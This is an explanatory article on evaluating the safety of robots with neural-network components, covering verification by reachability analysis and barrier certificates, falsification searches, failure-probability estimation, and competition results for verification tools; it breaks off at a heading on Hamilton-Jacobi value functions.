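# Verification, falsification and estimation: three ways to evaluate the safety of robots with learned components

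## The closed loop and the three questions asked about its safety

Evaluating a robot's safety means finding out whether it can cause harm where people intend to use it, and how often it would. Many robots now contain a learned component, a part (usually a neural network) whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. The network may only estimate the distance to an obstacle from a camera image, or it may be the robot's whole policy, the function that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Either way, an engineer cannot check it line by line, and researchers have developed three approaches to evaluating such a robot. Verification means trying to prove that the robot cannot fail, falsification means searching for a failure, and estimation means measuring how often failures happen. All three deal with the robot and its surroundings together, because a robot's actions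 change what it senses next.

### Why accuracy on a dataset does not settle safety

When a network that steers a car makes a mistake, the car ends up slightly to one side, and the next camera image comes from that new position. Engineers call this arrangement, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs, a closed loop. A network that labels photographs is not in a closed loop, because its mistakes don't change the next photograph. Let s be the state of the robot and its environment, π the policy, and x any outside influence, such as a gust of wind. The next state is F(s, π(s), x), where F represents the physics and the reactions of other people and vehicles.

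This breaks the usual logic of testing a network on data held back from training, which requires the test data to resemble what the network will meet in use. Here the network's own actions help determine what it meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. If the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, the expected number of mistakes over a run of T steps can reach about T²ε, rather than the Tε that simple multiplication would give. A first mistake can occur at any of the T steps, each time with a probability of about ε, and it may carry the robot into situations absent from the recordings. In the worst case, the policy then picks a wrong action at every later step, adding up to T further mistakes.

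A policy that makes ten decisions a second for 100 seconds makes 1,000 decisions per run. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions, simple multiplication gives an average of 0.1 mistakes per run, while the quadratic bound gives a worst case of 100. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth. They also show that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run with the expert back in control. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

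For robots the quadratic figure may be too low. It assumes that the policy matches the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is reasonable for chess moves but not for steering angles, where a network is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which the error during execution exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though the physical systems in their examples are stable, meaning that they damp out disturbances when left alone. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to tell which one it faces. A policy that copies the expert closely must then destabilise one of them. In a simulation of the hard case, sending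 no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned policies they tried.

The result covers only policies that are smooth and deterministic, or nearly so. Simchowitz and colleagues found that the problem was much less severe for policies that commit to several actions at a time, and expert data that cover a wide enough range of situations remove it. But if the physics itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings avoids the problem in the worst case.

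Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to imitate an automated expert's steering in CARLA, a driving simulator. They compared each network's mean squared steering error on recorded data with the share of trips it completed when driving in an unfamiliar town. Among the half of the networks with the lower steering error, the correlation between the two measures had an absolute value of only 0.39. Of two networks with similar prediction accuracy, one crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. Their accuracy could be similar because a large error lasting a second or so barely changes an average over hours of driving.

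The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added recordings from two cameras that pointed 30 degrees to either side. This fits the theory, because those images resemble what a car sees after drifting off the expert's course. The whole comparison took place in simulation. The researchers expected the weak correlation to carry over to real roads, but not necessarily the exact figures.

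More recently, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results when it compared published scores for current driving models on two kinds of benchmark. In an open-loop benchmark, the model proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the recorded traffic does not react. In a closed-loop benchmark, the model drives and simulated traffic reacts. For seven models, the distance between the proposed path and the reference path in the recording had a reported rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, although the seven pairs of numbers printed in the paper give about −0.14. An open-loop score that checks the proposed path for collisions, lane departures and progress had a much stronger rank correlation with the closed-loop score, 0.90 across eight models.

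The 0.90 is a correlation with the closed-loop driving score, which does not measure safety alone. The score combines completed distance with penalties, some of them for driving too slowly. SafeDrive, the model with the best collision record on the open-loop benchmark, dropped from third place to fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. The collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, treats even the better open-loop scores as proxy evidence that cannot replace closed-loop tests.

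### What the evaluator varies, and what counts as a failure

A closed-loop evaluation must specify what can vary between runs, such as the robot's starting position, sensor errors, the wind or a pedestrian's behaviour. Each such variation is called a disturbance, written x. In a run of many steps, x is a sequence of values, so the number of possible disturbances grows exponentially with the length of the run. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) holds the robot and the rules of its environment fixed, so x alone determines what happens.

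The evaluator also needs a specification, a precise statement of what counts as safe behaviour over a run. It usually covers both the robot and its surroundings, since whether a robot hits a pedestrian depends on the movements of both. In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. They write this rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, so that a computer can check a recorded run automatically. When a specification says that some bad event never happens, as this one does, a single recorded run is enough to show a violation.

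The safety margin f(x) is a number that is negative when a run violates the specification and larger when the run is safer. For the two aircraft, one can take the horizontal separation minus 500 feet and the vertical separation minus 100 feet, keep the larger of the two at each moment, and then take the smallest value over the whole flight. A result of 2 means the flight barely met the specification, while 3,000 means the aircraft were never close. This formula is somewhat arbitrary, because horizontal and vertical feet need not matter equally, and another reasonable formula could rank the safe flights differently. The choice can greatly affect a search that uses f to decide where to look next, but it doesn't affect a proof or a failure rate, which depend only on the sign of f.

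Finally, the operating distribution P₀ assigns probabilities to the disturbances. Evaluators build it from expert judgement or fit it to recorded data. It describes the conditions in which the robot is meant to operate, and any situation the evaluators leave out has probability zero in every later calculation.

Methods also differ in how much information about the robot they require. White-box methods use the equations of motion and the weights of the network, while black-box methods use only the outcomes observed from running the system. Corso and colleagues note that some systems are white-box in principle but black-box in practice, because an analyst may have all the weights of a network with millions of parameters and still be unable to reason about them.

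### The three questions as formulas

With these definitions the three questions take one line each.

- Verification: is f(x) ≥ 0 for every allowed x?
- Falsification: find an x with f(x) < 0.
- Estimation: compute p = P₀(f(X) < 0).

A disturbance is "allowed" if it belongs to a set that the evaluator fixes in advance. The capital X in the third line is a disturbance drawn at random from P₀, and p is the failure probability. An x that makes f negative is a counterexample.

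The answers constrain one another, though not symmetrically. One allowed counterexample refutes the claim of verification, but a search that finds none does not prove the claim, because it may have missed one. If the claim is true and P₀ gives probability only to allowed disturbances, then p is zero, whatever the probabilities within that set. A proof therefore has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know how likely each disturbance is. A value of p above zero means that counterexamples exist but does not identify one.

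### A robot that stops in front of a wall

All three methods can be applied to a simple example, a robot that drives straight at a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 4/4, or 1 metre. A learned component estimates the distance to the wall from camera images, and the robot starts to brake when the estimate falls to 1.3 metres. If the estimate were perfect, the robot would stop 0.3 metres from the wall.

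Now let the estimate be too long by e metres throughout the run. When the estimate is 1.3 metres, the true distance is 1.3 − e metres, so after one metre of braking the robot is 0.3 − e metres from the wall. The disturbance x is the error e, the specification is that the robot does not hit the wall, and the safety margin is f(e) = 0.3 − e.

Suppose first that the error e is never more than 0.25 metres. Since f falls as e grows, the worst allowed case is e = 0.25, where the margin is 0.05 metres. This proves safety under the assumed bound, but somebody has to justify that the bound holds for every image the neural network might receive.

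If the error can be as large as 0.4 metres, the proof fails because a collision is possible. A search that keeps adjusting e to make f smaller ends at e = 0.4, where f is −0.1. In that run, the robot begins to brake 0.9 metres from the wall and hits it at about 0.6 m/s. An engineer can replay the run and look for the cause. The search neither requires nor provides an estimate of how likely such an error is.

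For the third question, suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The robot hits the wall when e exceeds 0.3 metres, which is three standard deviations above the mean, so p is about 0.00135, or one run in 740. This figure is sensitive to the assumptions: if the estimate is 5 centimetres too long on average, the threshold is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and p rises to about 0.0062, more than four times as much.

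These three answers do not contradict each other, because each rests on a different assumption about the same error. But if the error follows the normal distribution, the premise of the proof is false, because the estimate is more than 0.25 metres too long on about one run in 160.

How errors persist over time also matters. The example assumed one error for the whole run, as might happen if the wall has an odd texture. Suppose instead that the robot takes a reading every 10 centimetres, at 1.4 metres, 1.3 metres and so on, and that each reading has an independent error from the same normal distribution. A collision now requires a series of readings to be too long, since a single reading at or below 1.3 metres starts the brakes. The probability of a collision is then about two in a million. The network is exactly as accurate on any single image as before, so a test on separate images would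 show no difference between the two robots. The search would still find a collision if errors of 0.4 metres are allowed, because it can apply that error to every reading.

### Trials without a failure

In the example, a formula gave p. For most robots there is no formula, and the simplest way to estimate p is to run n independent trials under P₀ and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is often zero, so a count of zero does not show that p is zero.

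A clean record does support an upper bound on p, the probability of failure per trial. The probability of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n trials without a failure put p below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the approximation is good once n is above 30 or so.

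The stopping robot shows that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. With p = 0.00135, a thousand trials would pass without a collision about one time in four. The bound from such a record is 0.003, which is correct but not very reassuring. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million runs takes three million clean trials. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade article, reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for self-driving cars. Showing at 95% confidence that the fatality rate is no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a fatality.

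The bound holds only under conditions that are easy to forget. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) describes the RAND argument as straightforward classical inference that assumes no change in the system or in how people use it. This assumption is demanding for a robot with a learned component, because retraining the network produces a different system from the one that was tested. The bound also requires that failures be detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review clinical studies, uses the same 3/n bound for side effects and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. Similarly, a robot trial can't be counted as failure-free if nobody checked for light contact with the wall.

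The trials must also be random draws from P₀. A thousand runs of a falsification search that found no failures do not show that p is below 0.003, because the search chose its disturbances rather than drawing them from P₀. In an overview of black-box methods, the Stanford AI Lab listed as an open problem how sure one can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

### Where the division comes from, and how others draw it

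The division into verification, falsification and estimation, in those words, comes from *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020), which sorts existing work by how it defines the evaluation problem. Unlike the one above, its formula for p uses an adjustable threshold instead of zero and counts a margin exactly at the threshold as a failure.

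They favor estimation, and their paper proposes a method for it, neural bridge sampling. They argue that verification and falsification provide less information because both return only whether the system meets its specification. They add that in a setting such as city driving, it is trivial to show that some failure exists. Their argument is strong if P₀ is known, as they assume. It is weaker if P₀ is a guess, because error in the guess carries over to an estimate of p but not to a proof over all allowed disturbances. The argument also slightly understates the value of falsification, since a counterexample is a specific run that engineers can study to fix the system.

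Corso and colleagues divided the subject differently in the same year. Their survey excluded formal verification, meaning proof of safety against all disturbances, and listed three tasks for black-box methods: falsification, estimating the probability of failure, and finding the most likely failure. The most likely failure is the x with the highest probability under P₀ among those that violate the specification. In the wall example, with normally distributed errors, it is an error just above 0.3 metres. The search described earlier returned 0.4, where the normal density is about 33 times lower. An engineer with time to fix only one failure would usually rather know about the more likely one. This task requires a P₀, as estimation does, but returns a single run, as falsification does, and the same algorithms often work for it. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search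 for likely failures, is a well-known example.

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* uses a third arrangement. Its distributor, Penguin Random House, says the book covers falsification and failure probability estimation together as sampling-based methods, then turns to formal methods, including computing every state a system can reach. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* follows the same order. This arrangement groups the methods by technique. Falsification and estimation both run the system many times and can share a simulator, while a formal proof needs a mathematical model of the system.

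Grouping tools by the question they answer makes clear what a result entitles someone to claim, but some tools answer more than one question. Corso and colleagues note that formal verification can produce a counterexample when the system is unsafe, which answers the falsification question. Neural bridge sampling finds failures while estimating how often they occur.

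## Verification by computing every reachable state

For the robot in front of the wall, checking the largest allowed error was enough for a proof. This shortcut rarely works for a robot that follows a neural network, because the worst starting position could be anywhere in the allowed range. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) notes that neural networks can respond wrongly to very small changes in their input. Two runs that start a millimetre apart can therefore end differently, and even a million safe runs do not rule out a crash from an untested starting position.

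Verification is needed because only a proof covers the runs nobody tried. For robots with neural networks, the proof usually comes from reachability analysis, which follows all the runs together instead of one at a time. A tool computes the reachable set, which is every state the closed loop can be in at a given time, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance. If that set stays clear of the unsafe region, so does every run. With nonlinear physics and a neural network, computing the set exactly is generally intractable, so tools compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and may include others. The extra states can cause false alarms, but a real danger can't be missed because no reachable state is left out.

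### One control step with sets instead of numbers

Most digital controllers read the sensors at fixed intervals and hold each command until the next reading. A reachability tool follows the same cycle, but with sets of possible states and commands instead of single values. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a scheme in which the CROWN algorithm bounds the commands the network can give, and a second method then carries the set of states forward through the equations of motion while the command stays constant.

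Take a robot whose distance from the centre of its lane, x, lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the network gives the command u = −x and the next position is x + 0.5u. One cycle looks like this:

1. The set of positions, [−1, 1], enters the network.
2. The bounds on the command come out as [−1, 1].
3. The plant equation (engineers call the physical system under control the plant) gives a next position between −1 − 0.5 and 1 + 0.5, so the new set is [−1.5, 1.5].
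4. The tool compares this set with the unsafe region, say any position more than 2 from the centre. The two do not overlap, so the next cycle starts from [−1.5, 1.5].

On the second cycle the computed set grows to [−2.25, 2.25] and the check fails, even though the robot is safe. Its next position is x − 0.5x, so it halves its distance from the centre every cycle. The calculation is still valid, because the computed set after the first cycle, [−1.5, 1.5], includes the true set, [−0.5, 0.5]. The computed set is too large because step 3 combined the position 1 with the command 1, which the network never gives in that position. After ten cycles the computed set extends to about 58 on either side of the centre, and the true set to about 0.001. Much of the research on reachability is about keeping track of how the command depends on the state.

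### Bounding the output of a network

The same loss occurs inside the network. Many networks use the ReLU function, where relu(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a tiny network that computes y = relu(x) + relu(−x) for x in [−1, 1] outputs the absolute value of x, so y ranges over [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately by [0, 1] and adds the bounds to get [0, 2]. This is twice as wide as the true range, because the first term reaches 1 only at x = 1, where the second term is 0.

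Linear bounds do better. If z can be anywhere in an interval [l, u] that contains zero, relu(z) lies below the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins its values at the two ends. It also lies above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. Here l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper lines are

- relu(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5
- relu(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

When we add them, the terms in x cancel and leave y ≤ 1. With α = 0, both terms are at least zero, so y ≥ 0. The result is [0, 1], the true range.

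CROWN and its successors do this for entire networks. They work backward from the output to the input, so terms in the same variable can cancel along the way. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, this calculation takes about as long as the backward pass that computes gradients in training. The tools can also adjust each α to tighten the bounds.

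Linear bounds are not always exact, however. Let y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), again for x in [−1, 1]. This could be a motor command. It stays at zero for negative x, follows x up to 0.5 and then levels off, so its true range is [0, 0.5]. Intervals give [−0.5, 1]. The best linear bounds give [−0.25, 0.75], which is narrower but still twice as wide as the true range.

Splitting the input range at zero removes the error. For x in [−1, 0], both terms are zero. For x in [0, 1], the first term equals x, and linear bounds on the second give 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5. The two halves together give the true range. Splitting helps because a ReLU is linear when its input can't change sign, so it needs no approximation.

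Branch-and-bound automates the splitting. α,β-CROWN, the verifier in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, computes bounds for a box of inputs, sets the box aside if it passes, and otherwise cuts it in two and tries again on each half. It can choose where to cut by multiplying the box's width in each direction by the slope of the bound in that direction and picking the direction with the largest product. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes can rise steeply with the number of state variables. Cutting each of 12 variables in half produces 4,096 boxes, and cutting each into ten parts produces a trillion.

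### Why errors grow over a run

In the lane example, the tool did not track how the command depends on the position. A zonotope can preserve this dependence. It is a set defined by a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. If the position is a, with a in [−1, 1], the zonotope represents the command as −a, using the same coefficient. The next position is then a − 0.5a = 0.5a, so the set shrinks as it should. Linear equations introduce no error into a zonotope. When the network or the physics is nonlinear, the tool adds vectors to cover the approximation error. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the coefficients, so they can describe curved sets.

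Taylor models express the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval large enough to cover the polynomial's error. They suit nonlinear equations of motion, and several current tools use them for the plant and linear bounds or zonotopes for the network. The way a tool combines the two strongly affects how tight its results are. Early tools often bounded the network by itself and passed the bounds to separate software for the plant, and the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that this frequently led to large over-approximation errors.

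Tran and Xiang describe another representation, star sets, which can give the exact reachable set when the controller uses ReLUs and the physics is linear and modeled in discrete time steps. However, the number of pieces in an exact calculation can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Any approximate method adds some error at each step, and it then has to carry the surplus states, which the robot can't actually reach, forward along with the real ones. If the physics or the controller pushes neighbouring states apart, the surplus grows even without new approximation errors. Rotation can also inflate a set, which researchers call the wrapping effect. Suppose a square set of states turns by 45 degrees at every step, and the tool encloses the result in an upright box that it uses as the starting set for the next step. Each box is about 1.41 times as wide as the last. After eight steps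 the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

The choice of representation affects how well verifiers perform in practice. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduced CLIPPER, a verifier that applies branch-and-bound to the network and the physics together but reports each set as an upright box. The paper compared it with CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich that uses polynomial zonotopes, on discrete-time versions of standard benchmarks. On a car-like robot that turns as it drives, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13, probably because of wrapping. On two of the larger systems, with 6 and 12 state variables, CLIPPER computed its sets within 15 seconds, while CORA's results were inconclusive. CLIPPER can also split a set in the middle of a run. In two tests, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than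 splitting only at the start, for the same number of pieces.

### Verified, falsified or unknown

A tool can return "verified" when the over-approximation stays clear of the unsafe region and, if the specification requires it, ends up inside the goal. "Falsified" requires an actual run that violates the specification. An overlap between the over-approximation and the unsafe region isn't enough, because it may contain only states the robot can't actually reach. If the tool exhausts its method or its time without finding a proof or a violating run, it returns "unknown".

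Verification tools therefore also search for failures. CORA first simulates random runs, then checks any violating run with reachability analysis, because numerical error could make a safe run look unsafe. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, also includes a search based on sampling. JuliaReach tries particular starting points. On an airplane benchmark, it started from the highest allowed value of every variable, found a violation within seven control periods, and computed a set around that run to confirm it.

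An "unknown" result means that the tool could not determine whether the robot is safe. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the annual ARCH competition, which runs several tools on the same problems. CORA returned "unknown" for a neural network that balances a double pendulum. CROWN-Reach verified the same network against the same specification in 67 seconds, after dividing the starting states into 225 boxes. JuliaReach also verified it, using 72 boxes and taking about 14 minutes. Someone who treated CORA's answer as a sign of danger would have rejected a controller that two other tools proved safe, though CORA's answer was not evidence of safety either.

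### What tools could prove in 2026

The competition shows fairly clearly what size of problem these methods can handle. The four tools that took part in 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. There were 12 benchmarks, but not every tool reported results for all of them. The largest systems, an airplane and a quadrotor, have 12 state variables each. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The organisers ran all the tools on the same hardware but did not rank them.

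The table below covers some of the benchmarks. A time in seconds means the tool verified the system, and a dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | – | unknown |
| Double pendulum, first controller | unknown | 67.3 | – | 824.7 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
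| Cart-pole | 227.2 (reduced set) | unknown | – | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | not verified |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |

In the cruise-control example, a car travels at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly slows down. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the car's acceleration, updating it every tenth of a second. For the next five seconds, the gap between the cars must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds. CORA proved in 3.2 seconds that it does, for every combination of starting positions and speeds in the allowed ranges. Simulations without a failure would only have bounded the probability of failure for one assumed distribution of those positions and speeds.

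The scenario is narrow, though. The lead car always brakes in the same way, so the proof doesn't cover harder braking. The gap also starts well above the required distance of about 52 metres, and the proof covers only the first five seconds. Covering a longer period would need more steps and accumulate more error. Certificate functions are attractive partly because they can cover unlimited time.

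The tools have so far failed to verify spacecraft docking over the full range of starting conditions, even though its physics is linear. One spacecraft approaches another, and its speed must stay below a limit that depends on the distance between them. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the set of reachable states it computed grew far too large over the 40-second run. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear specification, the only one in the competition. The starting conditions may also contribute. At the corner where the spacecraft starts closest and fastest, its speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, which leaves almost no room for over-approximation error. JuliaReach did verify the system after halving the range of starting velocities.

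The cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, seems to be hard to verify because of the number of steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run contains 500 decisions, each of which can add error. CORA verified this benchmark only after reducing each side of the set of starting states to 40% of its length. Because there are four state variables, the proof covers only about 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach's results list its "unknown" under "Balancing", which is almost certainly the same benchmark.

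CORA reached a definite verdict on 21 of the 23 problem instances it reported, counting the reduced cart-pole. That is a high success rate on small systems, but progress on the harder problems has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks and included a fifth tool, NNV, which is based on star sets. The four tools that returned in 2026 had almost the same verified, falsified and unknown instances as in 2025. The main improvement was in speed, as with JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum, which had taken 40 minutes in 2025. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that larger networks, richer physics or harder specifications would help drive further development.

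The size of the network is only part of the obstacle. Tran and Xiang noted in 2020 that researchers had already applied star-set methods to image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters. Those classifiers stood alone, however, and the analysis passed through each network once. In a closed loop, the analysis passes through the network at every control step, and each pass starts from the errors of the one before. (Controllers that act on camera images raise a further problem, because the proof then needs a mathematical description of what the camera would see.)

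### Training a controller to be verifiable

The navigation benchmark suggests that some of these limits can be avoided by choosing a controller that makes the proof easier. A simple robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal region after six seconds. Two networks of the same size perform the task. The first was trained with standard reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. The second was trained with a procedure that represents uncertainty about each state as a set and updates the weights using the whole set.

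CORA took 411.6 seconds to verify the standard controller and had to split the set of starting states repeatedly. It verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one, which it verified only six times faster. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller. The speedup varied a lot between tools, but the robust controller was easier to verify for every tool with results on both.

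A likely reason is that training on sets discourages the network from reacting very differently to neighbouring states, so its bounds stay tight. It may do this by keeping the ranges of ReLU inputs small or away from zero. When the input ranges from l to u across zero, the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line is −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 for [−1, 1] and 0.05 for [−0.1, 0.1]. If the interval doesn't cross zero, there is no gap. Smaller gaps leave less error for the next control step.

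Other training methods use the verifier more directly. As Li and colleagues explain, linear bound propagation is differentiable, so a training algorithm can calculate how small changes in the weights affect the bounds and adjust the weights to tighten them. Alternatively, the algorithm can search for states that violate the specification, add them to the training data and train again until a verifier accepts the result.

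These methods help only if the designers decide they want a proof before they choose the controller, because they don't make an existing network easier to verify. A controller described as robust can still fail verification. The competition's double-pendulum benchmark includes a second controller, described as "more robust", with a tighter specification, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all showed that it violates that specification.

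### How a verdict depends on its assumptions

A proof covers exactly the behaviour that the evaluators allow. The competition's aircraft benchmark, a version of the collision-avoidance system VerticalCAS, illustrates this. An aircraft flies toward an intruder that stays at a constant altitude. Every second, one of nine small neural networks picks an instruction for the pilot, such as "do not descend" or "climb". The previous instruction determines which network is used. The specification requires the two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically over ten one-second steps.

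The pilot's response is a disturbance. For most instructions the benchmark allows several accelerations, and the specification should hold for all of them. Because some tools can't handle all the combinations efficiently, the organisers also accept two simpler versions. In one, the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. In the other, the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed both versions and agreed on every verdict:

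| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Mid-range response | Worst-case response |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 | falsified | falsified |

At −22.5, the two columns differ only in their assumption about the pilot. The benchmark's equations show that even a small difference in the pilot's acceleration can determine whether the aircraft violates the specification. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending. Suppose the network tells the pilot from the first second to stop descending or to climb. The allowed accelerations then range from a quarter to a third of gravity. If the pilot chooses the middle value, 9.4 feet per second squared, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder gets no closer than 102.8 feet. At the lowest value, 8.05, the separation falls to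 97.7 feet in the third second, which violates the specification.

"Verified" in the middle column is correct only for a pilot who responds in exactly the same way every time. The full specification covers every allowed response, including the worst case, so the aircraft fails it at −22.5. The pass at −19.5 is also limited, because choosing the most dangerous acceleration at each second might not produce the most dangerous run. A different choice could lead to different instructions later. The analysis also covers only the four climb rates in the table, so it does not show whether the aircraft is safe at −21.

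Assumptions about timing can change a verdict in the same way. immrax can't represent a command that stays constant between sensor readings, so it assumes that the network reacts continuously. On a benchmark with a single pendulum, the other three tools verified the controller, while immrax found a violation. Both answers can be right, because they concern different closed loops. (On attitude control, another benchmark where this matters, the 2026 report lists immrax's result as falsified in a table but describes it as verified in the text.)

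Akinwande and colleagues changed the timing in another way, by replacing the continuous physics with discrete steps and assuming that each variable keeps its current rate of change until the next step. In one benchmark, the controller must bring a cart on a spring into a target region within five seconds. In the competition, all four tools verified two controllers for this task in continuous time. With half-second steps, Akinwande and colleagues found simulated runs of both controllers that missed the target.

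## Verification by certificate functions, proven or checked on samples

Reachability analysis computes a new set of states for every control step, so a proof about five seconds of driving does not cover the sixth. A certificate function can cover unlimited time. It is a function of the system's state, with properties that imply the system never enters the unsafe region, and engineers can check those properties without following a run from start to finish. The hard part is finding the function. Engineers can derive or compute one for a small system, but for larger systems they usually train a neural network to approximate it, then either prove that the network has the required properties or check them on random samples.

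### Three conditions that imply safety

The best-known kind is the barrier certificate, which *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) credits to Prajna (2006). Let B assign a number to every state of the closed loop. B is a barrier certificate if

- B is at least 0 in every state where the robot may start,
- B is below 0 in every unsafe state, and
- B cannot cross from zero or above to below zero along any trajectory.

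On any trajectory from an allowed starting state, B begins at zero or above and, by the third condition, stays there. B is negative in every unsafe state, so the trajectory never reaches one, however long it runs.

Nagumo's theorem reduces the third condition from a check of every trajectory to a check of individual states. If B varies smoothly, it can only become negative along a trajectory by passing through zero, so it is enough that dB/dt ≥ 0 in every state where B is zero. This rate depends only on the slope of B and how the system is moving. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also require the slope of B to be nonzero wherever B is zero. To see why, suppose a robot's position s falls at 1 metre per second and negative positions are unsafe. If B = s³, then dB/dt = −3s², which is zero at s = 0, so the condition holds there even though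 the robot enters the unsafe region.

Control barrier functions use a stricter condition, such as dB/dt ≥ −αB for some positive constant α, in all states where B is at least zero. B may then fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero, and it never drops below its starting value times e^(−αt), which is never negative. Engineers also use this condition while the robot is running to correct unsafe commands from a policy.

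### A certificate for the stopping robot

For the robot that drives toward a wall, let d be its distance to the wall, v its speed and a its deceleration under full braking. A suitable certificate is B = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If the robot has gone past the wall's surface, d is negative and so is B.

Under full braking, d falls at rate v and v falls at rate a, so v²/(2a) also falls at rate v and B stays constant. At constant speed only d changes, so B falls at rate v. The robot is safe exactly when it brakes no later than when B reaches zero, because braking can't raise B once it is negative. At 2 m/s, with a deceleration of 2 m/s², B equals d − 1. A robot that brakes 1.3 metres from the wall has B = 0.3 and stops 0.3 metres away, as before, but the same function now covers every speed and starting distance.

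The distance d alone would not work as a certificate. When d reaches zero at a positive speed, it keeps falling, because no command can stop the robot instantly. Formulas for more complicated robots can fail for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues tried several on a simulated car that has to stay on a race track. One standard formula combines the distance to the edge of the track with that distance's rate of change. Its "safe" set included many states from which the car could not stay on the track, because the formula leaves out the limits on acceleration.

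A certificate also depends on the equations of motion. If the floor is slippery and the robot brakes at only 1.5 m/s², B falls at rate v/4 during braking, and a robot that starts to brake at 1.3 metres hits the wall. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a test of a physical four-legged Unitree GO2 robot on a slippery, sideways-sloping ramp. When a controller corrected the robot's commands with a barrier function that did not account for disturbances, the slope consistently pushed the robot out of the safe set.

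The usual remedy is to require the conditions to hold for every disturbance within a stated bound. Suppose the stopping robot's network may overestimate the distance by up to 0.25 metres, and the robot takes a reading every tenth of a second. At 2 m/s, B can fall by 0.2 metres between readings. The robot must then brake as soon as the estimated distance is 1.45 metres or less, where its estimate of B is 0.45 metres, rather than at 1 metre.

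### The Hamilton-Jacobi value function

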